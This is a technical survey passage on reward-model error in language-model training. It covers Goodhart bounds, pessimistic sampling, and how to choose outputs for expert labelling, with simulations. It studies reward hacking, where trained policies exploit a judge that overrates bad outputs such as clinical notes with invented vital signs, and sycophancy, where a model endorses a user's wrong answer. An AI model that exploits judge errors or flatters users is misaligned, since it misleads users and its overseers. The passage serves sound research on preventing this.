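E_μ̂[h] ≥ E_μ̂[j] − M√C(μ̂) ≥ E_μ*[j] − M√C(μ*) ≥ E_μ*[h] − 2M√C(μ*).

The first and last steps use the bound on the judge's error, and the middle step holds because μ̂ is the maximiser. Regret is therefore at most 2M√C, which is within a factor of 8 of the lower bound.

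Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, penalises the χ² divergence itself, which makes sampling simple. It aims to give each response the probability

π(x) × max(0, j(x) − λ) / b,

where b is the weight of the penalty and λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. These probabilities rise linearly with the judge's score, whereas those of a tilt rise exponentially. The regret is at most a constant times M√C + bC + M²/b, and setting b = M/√C makes this proportional to M√C. The algorithm needs about R√C/M samples, apart from logarithms, and drawing more does not weaken the guarantee. In the three-response case it chooses the overrated response 0.8% of the time and has a regret of 0.005. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, had already used a χ² penalty in training, and showed that a KL penalty can miss this guarantee whatever its weight.

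The experiments only partly match the theory. With the small language model Phi-3-Mini and the weakest of four reward models, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers to school mathematics problems (Best-of-N) lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, Best-of-N gained 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that Best-of-N has a near-optimal guarantee when every answer is either right or wrong and the best policy is the base model restricted to right answers, because the average ratio then equals the largest ratio.

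### When optimism does better

A method that protects against the worst case gives up some performance when the reward model is reliable. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, try to choose between optimism and pessimism for each prompt. Optimism means exponential weights, with Best-of-N as the extreme case, and pessimism means the linear weights of a χ² penalty. Their method uses the Tsallis divergence, a family with a parameter α that gives the KL divergence as α approaches 1 and the χ² divergence at α = 2.

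The method sets α from the shape of the judge's scores. For scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it models the share of responses within u of the maximum as u^(1/κ). A larger κ means that more responses score near the top. The method estimates κ from the highest √N scores and sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is typically the median estimate of κ across prompts. It is therefore optimistic when high scores are rare and finding them is the main difficulty, and pessimistic when they are common.

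The theory behind this rule is weaker than the lower bounds above, because it compares upper bounds on a stand-in for regret. Hsu and colleagues argue that, for large κ, exponential weights multiply the judge's error by about 1 + 1/(4λ²κ), which grows rapidly as the temperature λ falls. With κ = 100 and λ = 0.001, this formula gives about 2,500, but the exact factor is 1.03, because 93% of responses score within 0.001 of the maximum and the weights barely distinguish them. Also, κ describes only the shape of the scores, so a judge whose top scores are correct can have the same κ as one whose top scores are wrong.

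The experiments are more persuasive. Hsu and colleagues raised N from 1 to 1,024 on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using several base and reward models. In many combinations, the accuracy of optimistic selection rose and then fell, while that of pessimistic selection levelled off early. The adaptive method generally reached a higher peak accuracy than pessimistic selection, without the later fall seen with optimistic selection. Its estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than about 50 samples.

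### Heavy-tailed errors

An older construction uses errors with no upper limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. They prove that if the base model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the base model below ε.

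The policy raises the total probability of outputs scoring above a threshold t to c/t, leaving their relative probabilities unchanged. These outputs contribute at least c to the average score. The KL divergence from the original policy is roughly c/t times the logarithm of one over the original probability of exceeding t. For a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t rises. The table uses c = 10.

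| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | KL divergence if the tail is x⁻³ | KL divergence if the tail is e⁻ˣ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small divergence cannot change its average much, so almost all of the gain in score is error. The usual formula for the optimum also does not apply, because the normalising constant Z_f is infinite for every β and so no tilt exists.

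A χ² penalty would be large for this policy. For the x⁻³ tail, the χ² divergence is about 100,000 at the lower threshold and 100 million at the higher one. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, under a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence of order above 1, the reward cannot grow without bound if its tail is sub-Weibull, a class that includes some heavy tails but not power laws such as x⁻³.

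With light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward, Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite. If the true reward is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, its average under the optimal policy grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens. Independence matters here. In one of their examples, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy has normal noise with variance 4 only when the true reward is between −1 and 1. The proxy is right on average at every level of true reward. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from noise on mediocre outputs, and selecting ever higher scores leaves the average true reward near 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the noisy outputs those with true reward near 1 are the likeliest to pass a high threshold.)

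The reward models they examined appeared light-tailed, so they suspect that this kind of dependence explains the fall in true reward that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured. They also note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. The table shows that some error balls include such a bound.

| Ball | Largest error on an output with base probability s | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sup-norm | M | Excluded |
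| L1, unweighted sum | M | Excluded |
| Variance with oscillation cap S | S, relative to any other output | Excluded |
| L1 weighted by π | M/s | Allowed |
| L2 under π | M/√s | Allowed |

Strictly, a model with a finite number of outputs cannot have a heavy-tailed reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume a finite set of outputs, but the useful limit on the errors comes from their cap. With an oscillation of at most 2 and β = 5, as in the first toy case, a kind of output that the ideal policy produces once in a million samples can make up at most 2.2% of the plug-in policy's samples.

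### Rare outputs in ordinary training

Most of these constructions place a large error on outputs that are rare under the distribution used to measure the error, and optimisation then moves the policy towards those outputs. (In the example with two good responses, the method cannot identify the better of two uncommon responses.) An error of size e on outputs with total probability s adds only s·e² to the mean squared error. A guarantee must therefore limit the error on rare outputs, keep the policy away from them, or measure the error on the outputs that the trained policy will produce.

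These constructions don't show how often ordinary training meets such a case. Fluri and colleagues point out that their definition counts a distribution as unsafe if even one bad reward model passes the test, however unlikely training is to produce it. Neural networks usually do better than the worst case. The constructions let the error on each kind of output vary freely, but a reward model that has learned to penalise harmful answers in twenty languages may well penalise them in a twenty-first.

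The optimiser also has to find the bad output. Reinforcement learning updates only on the outputs it samples, whereas the exact tilt reweights every string the base model could write. An output with probability 10⁻¹² will almost certainly not appear in a run that generates a million responses, unless training first makes similar outputs more common. Best-of-N has the same limitation, so its bad case gives the overrated response a probability of about 1/N.

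The practical danger therefore comes mainly from errors that are rare enough for the developer's labels to miss but common enough to appear in training. Suppose a judge overrates a kind of output that the base model produces once in 10,000 samples. If the developer labels 100 samples from the base model, there is a 99% chance that none will be of this kind, but a training run that generates a million responses will produce about 100 of them even if the policy never learns to favour them.

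## Which outputs to label: the sampling distribution that minimises the bound

A developer chooses the query distribution ρ before paying for any labels. The coverage bound, (β/2) × C × Var_ρ(h − r), grows with the coverage factor C, so the developer might choose a ρ that keeps C small. Since C depends on the unknown true reward, Dandapanthula and colleagues minimise its largest value over all rewards in the error ball. They call the solution the envelope, and it follows from Shtarkov's 1987 theorem about data compression.

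### The worst-case coverage factor

For an error ball F, define the worst-case coverage factor of ρ as

C(ρ) = max over f in F and over outputs x of π_f(x)/ρ(x).

Let π̄(x) be the largest value of π_f(x) over all rewards f in F, which is the highest probability that training on any reward in the ball could give to x. Since ρ(x) does not depend on f, C(ρ) is the largest value of π̄(x)/ρ(x) over all x.

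Now let Z be the sum of π̄(x) over all outputs. The largest ratio is at least as big as the average ratio under ρ, so

C(ρ) ≥ Σ ρ(x) × π̄(x)/ρ(x) = Z.

Therefore, no query distribution can have a coverage factor below Z. The envelope ρ*(x) = π̄(x)/Z attains this minimum, because every ratio is then exactly Z. It is the only minimiser, because any other distribution gives some output less probability than ρ*, so its ratio at that output exceeds Z.

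The sum Z roughly counts the non-overlapping policies that training could produce. It is 1 if the ball contains a single reward and 2 if it contains two rewards whose policies share no outputs, and it never exceeds the number of outputs. In the first toy case of invented vital signs (β = 5), a ball large enough to include the true reward contains one reward whose policy almost always writes the honest note and another whose policy almost always writes the invented note. Z is therefore close to 2, and the envelope produces each note about half the time, whereas the base model invents readings in one note out of a hundred.

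### The same sum in coding and reinforcement learning

A code built from a distribution Q uses log₂(1/Q(x)) bits for the string x. *Coding on countably infinite alphabets* (Boucheron, Garivier and Gassiat, 2008) defines the regret of a code on x as the extra bits it uses compared with the best source in a given class. Shtarkov showed that the largest regret over all strings is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to the highest probability that any source in the class gives x. This Q is the normalised maximum likelihood distribution, and its regret is the logarithm of the normalising sum. *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation* (2014) calls it an equaliser rule because its regret is the same for every string. If the sources are the tilts π_f, this distribution is the envelope and its regret is log₂ Z. This regret counts extra bits, not lost reward, so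 Shtarkov's theorem does not show that the envelope minimises the worst-case regret of the trained policy.

Coding theory also shows when Z is small. For n tosses of a coin with unknown bias, Boucheron and colleagues bound the regret by ½ log₂ n + 2 bits. For 1,000 tosses this is just under 7 bits, so Z is below 127 even though there are 2^1000 possible sequences. Z stays small because coins with similar biases produce similar sequences. A ball in which the judge could err in only a few ways would also have a small Z.

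If there are infinitely many strings, the sum can be infinite, which leaves the distribution undefined. According to *Entropic Strict Minimum Message Length and Its Connections to PAC-Bayes and NML* (2026), coding theorists then restrict the class, use a conditional version or weight the sources. Weighting would let a developer reduce the influence of implausible rewards without excluding them. Dandapanthula and colleagues restrict the class instead, by capping the oscillation of the judge's error.

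In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of C(ρ) is concentrability, the largest ratio between how often any policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. In *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) define coverability as the smallest concentrability over all data distributions. For each time step, they take the highest probability with which any policy reaches each state-action pair and sum these probabilities over all pairs. They prove that coverability equals the largest of these sums. When there is only one time step, this is the same sum as Z.

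They also prove that an optimistic online algorithm can benefit from low coverability without knowing the best data distribution. Under a standard assumption about the algorithm's value functions, total regret over T rounds grows like √(T × coverability), up to logarithmic factors. In their proof, a pair counts as new until earlier policies have visited it a certain expected number of times, and these thresholds, summed over all pairs, equal the coverability. A developer who keeps collecting labels as the policy changes might therefore benefit from a small Z without sampling from the envelope.

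Coverability doesn't increase when the same underlying state can appear as many different images, since no policy controls which image appears. But training a language model changes which wording appears, so Z can grow with the number of wordings if the judge's error can vary between them. If the ball instead allows only one error for each kind of output, shared by all its wordings, training on different rewards in the ball changes the balance between kinds but not the relative probabilities of wordings within a kind. Z is then at most the number of kinds, and wordings within each kind have the same relative probabilities under the envelope as under π_j.

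### Formulas for two balls

Write s for π_j(x), the probability that the plug-in policy gives to x, and consider the reward j + u. Its tilt gives x the probability

π_{j+u}(x) = s / ( s + Σ π_j(y) exp(−β(u(x) − u(y))) ),

where the sum covers every output y other than x. The probability of x is highest when u raises x as far as possible above everything else.

In a sup-norm ball of radius M, the largest difference is 2M, with u equal to M at x and −M elsewhere. The envelope before normalisation is therefore

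π̄(x) = s / ( s + (1 − s) exp(−2βM) ).

The other ball limits the variance of u under π_j to M² and its oscillation to S. Let d be the amount by which u(x) exceeds the average of u over the other outputs, weighted by π_j. The proof takes three steps:

- The variance of u is at least s(1 − s)d², the part due to the difference between x and the rest. So d is at most M/√(s(1 − s)), and the oscillation limit also keeps it below S.
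- The exponential function is convex, so for a given d the sum in the denominator is smallest when u is the same for all other outputs.
- A reward that raises only x, by σ(s) = min( M/√(s(1 − s)), S ), satisfies both limits and therefore attains the maximum.

The result is

π̄(x) = s / ( s + (1 − s) exp(−βσ(s)) ).

Without the limit S, every sufficiently rare string would have π̄(x) close to 1, and the envelope would be almost uniform over strings, nearly all of them nonsense. The limit keeps π̄(x) below s exp(βS), and therefore Z below exp(βS).

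For long texts, S matters far more than M. If S is at most 2M, the variance limit has no effect and the formula is the same as for a sup-norm ball of radius S/2. Even with M = 0.1 and S = 2, the variance limit affects only outputs that π_j produces more than 0.25% of the time, and a whole clinical note is rarely that probable. When no note is, the developer's estimate of the judge's root-mean-square error, which sets M, doesn't affect which notes the expert sees.

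The table shows the formula for β = 5, M = 1 and S = 2. The last column gives the chance that the rejection sampler described below keeps the output.

| Probability under π_j | Highest probability under any reward in the ball | Chance of being kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.99997 | 0.008% |
| 0.01 | 0.996 | 0.45% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.69 | 31% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.022 | 98% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0000022 | Almost 100% |

The envelope is roughly π_j with its probabilities capped. Outputs whose probability under π_j is well above exp(−βS), here 0.000045, all have about the same chance of being labelled, while those well below it keep their probabilities relative to one another.

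### Two ways to sample from the envelope

The envelope formula uses π_j, so a developer must first train a model on the uncorrected judge. Let w(s) = π̄(x)/s be the factor by which the unnormalised envelope raises an output's probability.

The simpler method is rejection sampling. The developer draws an output from π_j, calculates its probability from the model's token probabilities, and keeps it with probability exp(−βS) w(s). The kept outputs follow the envelope exactly and make up a share α = exp(−βS) Z of all draws. The two-note example needs about 11,000 draws for every note kept. Dandapanthula and colleagues calculate that the method needs from 1.02 to 2.5 × 10⁴⁵ draws in their finite test settings.

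The alternative is to train a model that samples from the envelope directly. The developer adds the bonus

b(x) = (1/β) log w(π_j(x))

to the judge's score and trains the base model on the total. The resulting tilt is proportional to π exp(βj) w, which is proportional to π_j w and therefore equals the envelope. The bonus lies between 0 and S and is larger for rarer outputs. A frozen copy of π_j provides the probabilities it needs. In small settings where Dandapanthula and colleagues could check the result, a natural-gradient optimiser always recovered the envelope, but the common optimiser Adam missed it in 216 of 486 runs at β = 6. They have not yet shown that the bonus method works for a language model writing free text.

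The paper's clinical experiment uses rejection sampling and sets S separately for each consultation so that the sampler keeps about 80% of notes. Longer notes have lower probabilities, so they need a larger S. S can range from 2 to 256, even though both rewards lie between 0 and 1 and their difference can therefore vary by at most 2. This range reflects a convenient sampling rate more than a belief about the judge. At S = 2 and the experiment's β of 10, the sampler would keep more than 99.9% of notes with probability below 10⁻¹², so for long notes the envelope would be practically the same as π_j.

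The acceptance rate also limits how much the envelope can improve on labelling samples from π_j directly. The worst-case coverage factor of π_j is at most exp(βS), and that of the envelope is α exp(βS). If the sampler keeps 80% of its draws, the envelope can lower the factor by at most a fifth. The two distributions also differ by at most 0.2 in total variation, so the probabilities they assign to any set of outputs differ by at most 0.2.

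### What the envelope minimises

For a given recalibrated reward r, the regret is fixed, so changing ρ changes only the bound on it. The two factors in the bound can move in opposite directions. The table uses the earlier worked case with β = 6, in which the base model produces the bad output 1% of the time and the judge overrates that output by 2 before correction and by 0.1 afterwards. The coverage factor is the largest ratio along the path from r to h.

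| Remaining error | Query distribution | Coverage factor | Variance of the error | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Base model | 80 | 0.04 | 9.5 |
| 2 | Equal weights | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.1 | Base model | 1.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | Equal weights | 2 | 0.0025 | 0.015 |

Equal weights are almost exactly the envelope here. Before correction, they make the coverage factor 40 times smaller but the variance 25 times larger, so the bound falls only from 9.5 to 6. The exact regret is 1.34 in both rows. After correction, equal weights make the bound 50 times larger. The envelope minimises the worst-case coverage factor, but not regret or the product of the coverage factor and the variance.

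The envelope minimises (β/2) S² C(ρ), the version of the bound with S² in place of the variance. But that version is never tighter than the earlier bound βS²/2, which does not involve ρ. In the worked case with S = 2, the earlier bound is 12 and the envelope's bound is about 24.

A smaller coverage factor therefore gives no useful guarantee on its own. If sampling from the envelope helps, it must be because labelling those samples lets the developer remove more of the harmful error.

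### How many labels are needed

Dandapanthula and colleagues show such an advantage in a simple model with one good output and K bad ones. The base model produces a bad output with probability ε, divided equally among the K. The true reward is 0 for the good output and −1 for each bad one, but the judge gives the good output 0 and each bad one γ > 0.

They correct the judge with a local rule. A labelled output gets its true reward, and every other output keeps the judge's score:

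r(x) = h(x) if x has a label, and j(x) otherwise.

A label therefore gives no information about other outputs, so each of the K errors needs its own label. The theorem also requires β to be large enough that the plug-in policy produces bad outputs at least half the time and the envelope gives every bad output a probability of at least 1/(2(K + 1)). The table gives the theorem's three parts, where δ is the permitted chance of an exception and L = log( K/(8 log(1/δ)) ). The last column uses K = 100, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

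| Query distribution | Result | Number of draws | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Some bad outputs remain unlabelled | Up to KL/(2ε) | 7,100 |
| Envelope | Every bad output gets a label | At least 2(K + 1) log(K/δ) | 1,536 |
| Any distribution | Some bad outputs remain unlabelled | Up to KL/2 | 71 |

The proof is a version of the coupon-collector problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect every item in a set. The logarithm arises because the last few items take the longest to collect. The base model needs roughly 1/ε times as many draws as the envelope because it produces bad outputs only a fraction ε of the time. No distribution can improve on the envelope's growth rate of K log K.

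Missing a few errors is harmful because training shifts the policy towards outputs the judge still overrates. With γ = 1 and β = 5, the theorem guarantees that at least 12 bad outputs remain unlabelled after 7,100 draws from the base model. These alone bring the trained policy's rate of bad outputs to at least 15%. Once every bad output has a label, the rate is about 0.007%.

These numbers count draws, including repeats. An expert needs to label each distinct output only once, so 7,100 draws from the base model would require at most 101 labels in this model. The extra expense is then mainly for generating text, which is usually inexpensive. Dandapanthula and colleagues intend the good output to represent a set of equally good ones, in which case most draws could be new and need their own labels. But replacing the single good output with many also changes the envelope.

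### When harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones

Suppose the good output is split into many equally likely harmless outputs, and the other numbers stay the same. The next table gives the expected number of draws until every bad output is labelled, with β = 5, γ = 1, M = 1 and S = 2.

| Harmless outputs | Base model | Plug-in policy π_j | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52,000 | 860 | 520 |
| 10,000 | 52,000 | 860 | 25,000 |
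| 1,000,000 | 52,000 | 860 | 46,000 |

The envelope is best when there is one harmless output. With 10,000 harmless outputs, it needs 29 times as many draws as π_j, even though its worst-case coverage factor is less than half as large (4,800 compared with 11,700). The formula for π̄ depends only on an output's probability under π_j, so it raises the probability of rare harmless outputs along with that of rare harmful ones. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that the number of labels grows with the number of rare harmless outputs.

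This comparison favours π_j because the judge overrates all the bad outputs equally. If it scored one bad output 2 points higher than another with the same base probability, π_j at β = 5 would produce the higher-scoring one 22,000 times as often. An expert labelling samples from π_j would probably see only the higher-scoring one, and training on the corrected judge would then favour the other. The envelope gives the two outputs similar probabilities if S is well above 2. It also raises the probability of good outputs that the judge underrates, which π_j may almost never produce.

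If the ball were defined over kinds of output, the number of harmless wordings would not matter. With one harmless kind and one harmful kind, the envelope would choose the harmful kind about half the time. The developer would then also need a correction rule that generalises within each kind, unlike the local rule in the theorem. Rewriting a judge's rubric can generalise in this way, since one labelled note with invented readings may be enough to justify a rule against all such notes.

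### Why greedy learners can do without the envelope

These results appear to conflict with Wu and colleagues' proof that greedy sampling has only logarithmic regret growth under a KL penalty. Greedy sampling trains on the current reward estimate.

The constants explain most of the difference. The online regret bound contains a factor of exp(β), and a separate theorem for data collected in advance requires a number of comparisons proportional to β exp(2β + 1) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the toy case, β is 5 and the judge's scores and the true rewards span 2 points, which is equivalent to β = 10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem then requires at least 60 × exp(21) comparisons, about 80 billion, before multiplying by the remaining factors and dividing by the permitted regret. A failure after several thousand labels from the base model is therefore consistent with the theorem.

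In the label-counting model, the base model's disadvantage is also at most about exponential in β. The theorem requires the plug-in policy to produce bad outputs at least half the time, so 1/ε is at most 1 + exp(βγ). The factor of 1/ε between the base model and the envelope is therefore within the exponential gap that Wu and colleagues allow.

The sampling procedures differ too. Dandapanthula and colleagues use "on-policy" for samples from the base model, all drawn before training. The online learner that Wu and colleagues analyse draws one response from its current policy and another from the base model, then updates after each comparison. If the current policy produces an overrated output 60% of the time, that output soon appears in a comparison. An underrated output may take much longer to appear because, with rewards between 0 and 1, the current policy can produce it up to exp(β) times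 less often than the base model does. The learner then relies mainly on the base model's responses to find it.

Wu and colleagues also assume that the true reward is in a list of N candidates, and their bounds grow with log N. A comparison can rule out candidates and so correct scores for responses nobody has seen. The local rule has no such list. If each of K outputs could independently be overrated or not, the list would need 2^K candidates and log N would grow in proportion to K.

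Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. Their simulations use β = 1 and six responses, where exp(β) is only 2.7, so they provide little evidence about strong optimisation. Ji and colleagues avoid the factor for a fixed number of separate options by deliberately overestimating rewards, which keeps their learner from neglecting an underrated option. But their learner observes noisy rewards directly instead of comparisons.

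### Optimal design and uncertainty

Optimal design is the branch of statistics that studies how to choose measurements before taking them. If each output has a separate unknown reward and all labels are equally noisy, the variance of the estimated reward of x is proportional to 1/ρ(x), so sampling every output equally minimises the largest variance. The envelope minimises the largest value of π̄(x)/ρ(x), so it is the same kind of design, except that each output's variance is weighted by the highest probability that output could have after training.

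Optimal design can also use similarities between outputs. If rewards depend linearly on d known features, the best design reduces the largest prediction variance to d times the noise variance divided by the number of labels, however many outputs are possible (Kiefer and Wolfowitz, 1960). A developer who knows which features cause the judge's errors could therefore need far fewer labels than the envelope formula suggests.

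Minimising the largest ratio can also be a poor way to reduce average regret. Suppose the trained policy will be close to one that produces two outputs with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, and the developer can buy 100 noisy labels. If the ball contains only that policy, the envelope is the policy itself, so it assigns 99 labels to the common output and one to the rare output. For small errors, regret is roughly proportional to the squared error in the difference between the two rewards. Buying 50 labels for each output instead makes the expected squared error, and hence the expected regret, about 25 times smaller, even though the coverage bound is about twice as high.

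Uncertainty-driven methods use the labels already collected to choose which outputs to label next, for example those on which several reward models disagree. The envelope stays fixed while the expert labels a batch, and its formula contains no estimate of where the judge is likely to be wrong. This can be an advantage if all the reward models share an error, because a method based on disagreement will miss it. If disagreement does reveal the errors, however, the envelope wastes labels on outputs that the judge already scores correctly.

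High uncertainty alone does not justify requesting a label. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) describes three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The algorithm it examines favours responses that might be much better than current estimates suggest, and draws both responses in each comparison from its current policy. It can keep comparing the two poor responses with each other, which gives no information about how either compares with the good one. With probability at least 16%, its policy stays at least 0.5 below the optimum for up to exp(βR)/2 rounds, where R is the largest reward the algorithm considers possible. (Li and Yan use β for the KL penalty's weight, which is 1/β here.) For β = 5 and R = 2, this is about 11,000 rounds.

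Always comparing new responses with the base model's can fail as well. If the base model usually produces a very poor response, the new response nearly always wins, so the result does not show which of two good responses is better. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Their regret bound contains no exponential factor, but for large β it grows roughly as √T over T rounds, much faster than the logarithmic bound for greedy sampling.

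Labels that give the true reward directly put every output on the same scale, so the developer doesn't have to choose a useful opponent for each one. The developer still has to decide which uncertain outputs matter. One option would be to prioritise outputs for which both π̄(x) and the disagreement between reward models are high, while reserving some labels for errors that the models share.

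## Simulations in which regret can be computed exactly

Regret is easy to calculate exactly when there are only a handful of outputs, though no one can do so for a real post-trained language model. Dandapanthula and colleagues compare query distributions in two such small settings. They know the true reward of every output and calculate the trained policy as an exact tilt. They correct the judge with the local rule, which changes only the scores of labelled outputs. Only the query distribution varies, so it must cause any difference beyond sampling noise.

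### Four overrated states

The numerical study has 5, 9 or 17 outputs, called states. Four of them are bad, with a true reward of −1 and a total base probability of 0.01. The rest are good, and their true reward and judge score are both 0. In the equal version the judge gives every bad state a score of 6, and in the unequal version it gives them 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. At β = 2, a policy trained on the uncorrected judge produces bad states almost every time, and its regret is 3.3 in the equal version and 4.0 in the unequal one.

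Labelling samples from the base model hardly helps, because only one draw in a hundred is a bad state. With five states and 64 labels, the average regret is still 3.39 and 3.96. The first of these is slightly worse than having no labels at all. The next table shows why. It gives the regret after the developer has corrected some of the bad states, starting with the most overrated, if all four have the same base probability. (In the simulations these probabilities vary slightly.)

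| Bad states corrected | Regret, equal version | Regret, unequal version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.29 | 3.98 |
| 1 | 3.44 | 3.83 |
| 2 | 3.64 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.97 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

In the equal version, a developer who corrects three of the four states is worse off than one who corrects none. Almost all of the trained policy's outputs are still bad, and the KL penalty is larger because the policy now concentrates on a single rare state. In the unequal version, the last state matters much less because a score of 1.5 raises its probability to only about 5%.

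The envelope gives each state roughly the same probability, so its draws soon include all the bad ones. In the unequal version, it removed more than 90% of the regret within 16 labels with five states, 32 with nine and 64 with seventeen. In the equal version, it needed up to twice as many. After 64 labels, regret was at least 3.0 lower than with base-model labels in the equal version and at least 3.7 lower in the unequal one, at every number of states. But after only 16 labels, the envelope had no advantage in the equal version with seventeen states, because sixteen draws include only two or three of the four bad states on average, and correcting three is not enough.

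Results at β = 0.5 and β = 6 follow the same pattern. In the equal version with five states, base-model labels leave a regret of 0.72 at β = 0.5 and 1.80 at β = 6, while the envelope's regret rounds to zero at both. Regret is lower at β = 6 than at β = 2 because the KL penalty is lighter, although the policy's outputs are just as bad.

Labelling the plug-in policy's own outputs fails in the unequal version. At β = 2, π_j produces the most overrated state 99.7% of the time, the second about once in 400 draws, the third once in 22,000 and the fourth once in 440,000. A batch of 64 labels therefore usually corrects only one state, and regret stayed above 3.4 at every budget and every number of states. Sampling from an equal mixture of π_j and the base model gave much the same result. The envelope brought regret below 0.2 with 64 labels.

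The envelope's advantage over π_j depends on the scores being unequal. When the scores are equal, π_j produces the four bad states about equally often and the good ones hardly ever, so it finds all four bad states in about 8 draws, however many good states there are. The envelope needs about 10 draws with five states and 35 with seventeen.

It also depends on the developer labelling only one batch. In the unequal version, once the developer corrects the most overrated state and retrains, the new policy produces the second most overrated state 96% of the time. After another correction, it produces the third 49% of the time. Three rounds with a few labels each would usually cut the regret to about 0.1. Retraining costs nothing in a simulation but is expensive for a language model, and Dandapanthula and colleagues leave repeated rounds to future work.

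### Two answers to each question

The sycophancy study uses probabilities and scores from real language models but allows only two outputs per question. Qwen3.8-27B, the actor, answers trivia questions after a user has tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and must choose between the correct answer and the user's. Its prompt includes a short factual text supporting the correct answer, so it is wrong only 3.1% of the time. The judge is the same model, prompted to award +1 for reinforcing the user's belief, 0 for a neutral answer or polite correction, and −1 for hostility. The true reward is 0 for the correct answer and −1 for the wrong one.

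The main panel has 58 questions whose answers the researchers could confirm, which gives 116 possible labels. At β = 4, the tilt towards the raw judge is wrong 37.7% of the time, while the tilt towards the true reward would be wrong 0.06%.

| Query distribution | Chance of drawing the wrong answer | Error after 64 draws | Error after 256 draws | Average draws to collect all 116 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
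| Base model | 3.1% | 37.4% | 33.5% | At least 14,200 |
| Plug-in policy π_j | 37.7% | 22.7% | 4.8% | 1,055 |
| Envelope | 50% | 20.3% | 2.1% | 450 |

The chance of drawing the wrong answer explains nearly all the other results in the table. The draws cycle through the questions, so each question gets four or five of the 256 draws. If each draw has an even chance of being the wrong answer, about 5% of the wrong answers remain unlabelled. Multiplying this by the original error of 37.7% gives 1.9%, close to the measured 2.1%. The same calculation gives 4.8% for π_j and 33% for the base model.

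The even split results from the chosen radii, M = 1.5 and S = 3. At β = 4, the unnormalised envelope for an answer with probability s under π_j is s/(s + (1 − s) exp(−12)). This exceeds 0.99 for any answer that π_j gives at least once in a thousand samples, so both answers have a probability of about one half. Tossing a fair coin would have given nearly the same results without a judge, a radius or a trained π_j. The numerical study does not separate the envelope from uniform sampling either, because at β = 2 the unnormalised envelope is about 0.98 or higher for every state. A developer who can list both answers to every question could also skip the sampling and have all 116 labelled.

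Counting distinct labels instead of draws is fairer to the base model. After 58 distinct labels, the error is 36.9% with base-model queries, 21.6% with π_j and 19.4% with the envelope. Base-model queries still give the highest error because most of the first 58 answers labelled this way are correct. With a smaller judge, Qwen3.5-9B, π_j has a slightly lower error than the envelope (21.5% against 21.9%).

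The harm from the judge's error grows quickly with optimisation pressure. These are the errors after 64 draws with the larger judge:

| β | No labels | Base-model labels | Envelope labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 12.6% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 37.7% | 37.4% | 20.3% |
| 8 | 89.5% | 87.3% | 47.3% |

A judge that preferred every wrong answer by 0.70 to 0.76 points would reproduce the whole "no labels" column, so the same mistake does minor harm at β = 1 but severe harm at β = 8. Sixty-four draws amount to about one per question, so roughly half of the wrong answers remain unlabelled even with the envelope. The resulting policy is still wrong more often than the untrained actor at every β.

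Labels can also increase the error. Dandapanthula and colleagues applied the corrected rewards to prompts in which the user denies the correct answer. The error with the raw judge was only 3.4%. Envelope labels reduced it to 2.4%, but base-model labels raised it to 4.6%. A label on a wrong answer gives it −1, the judge's lowest possible score, so it cannot raise the error. The increase must come from correct answers that the judge had scored above 0 and that the local rule reset to 0. If the judge scores both answers too high by the same amount, the policy is unaffected, but correcting only one of the scores changes it.

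The judge's bias in this study is deliberate, so the study is not evidence of how common such a bias is. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 corrective responses to each of many prompts containing a false belief. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They also prove that when there are many responses of each type, whether a tilt increases sycophancy depends on which type has the higher average of exp(βr), where r is the reward. A few agreeing responses with very high scores can therefore increase sycophancy at large β even if agreeing responses score lower on average. The two-answer study has only one wording per answer, so it leaves this effect out.

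### What it costs to sample from the envelope

In these small settings, Dandapanthula and colleagues could draw from the envelope directly because they had calculated its probabilities. Rejection sampling from π_j would have been slow. With five states and β = 2, it would need about 240,000 draws per accepted sample in the equal version and 13 million in the unequal version. In the two-answer study, it would need about 81,000 at β = 4 and 13 billion at β = 8. On a wider grid of 486 settings with up to 512 states, they allowed the sampler 200,000 draws per setting to collect 512 samples. It collected all 512 in 252 settings and none in 167.

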